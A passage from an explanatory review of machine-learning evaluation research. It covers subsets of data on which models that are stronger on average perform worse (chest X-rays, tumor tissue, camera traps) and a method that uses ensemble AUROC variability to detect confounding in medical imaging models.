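| Toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumor tissue, one hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
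| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumor tissue, another hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Animals in camera traps | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all images from the new hospital and −0.60 in the subset. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so small sample size does not explain the reversal. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, which suggests that the method does not just select hard examples. The result also held when the models used for the check had different architectures from those used for the search.

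*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), a news report on this work, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of −0.3 means that models that do better on average tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, with many exceptions.

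Shortcuts are a plausible explanation for these subsets, but wrong labels could have a similar effect. A better model disagrees with wrong labels more often, so it scores lower on mislabeled examples. This could matter most for the smaller subsets, or where two hospitals label the same finding differently. The comparison with the most misclassified examples makes uniformly random label errors a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out systematic errors.

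The method also returns a list of examples rather than the name of an attribute, so an analyst has to work out what the examples have in common before stratifying by it. For the chest X-rays, the researchers could compare the subset with medical records. One category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68%) than in the whole hospital (61%). For most of the other datasets, no such records existed, and AI-generated descriptions were unreliable.

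In *Ensemble Variability as a Signal of Confounding in Medical Imaging Models*, Lal-Trehan Estrada, Sheth and colleagues (2026) look for signs of confounding in how much scores vary across models. They made versions of datasets with increasing amounts of confounding, trained an ensemble of models on each version, and compared the distributions of AUROC on training, validation and test data. As confounding increased, the AUROCs on the three sets moved closer together and varied less. One likely reason is that an easy shortcut works equally well in all three sets, so every model learns it. They tested this on eye photographs of patients with diabetes and on brain scans with tumors, then applied the method to predictions about stroke treatment, where they suspected hidden confounders.

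To use the method, the analyst does not need to identify the confounder but must know which examples it might affect. An easy task without any confounder could also give high, stable scores on all three sets, so such scores are only a reason to examine the data more closely.
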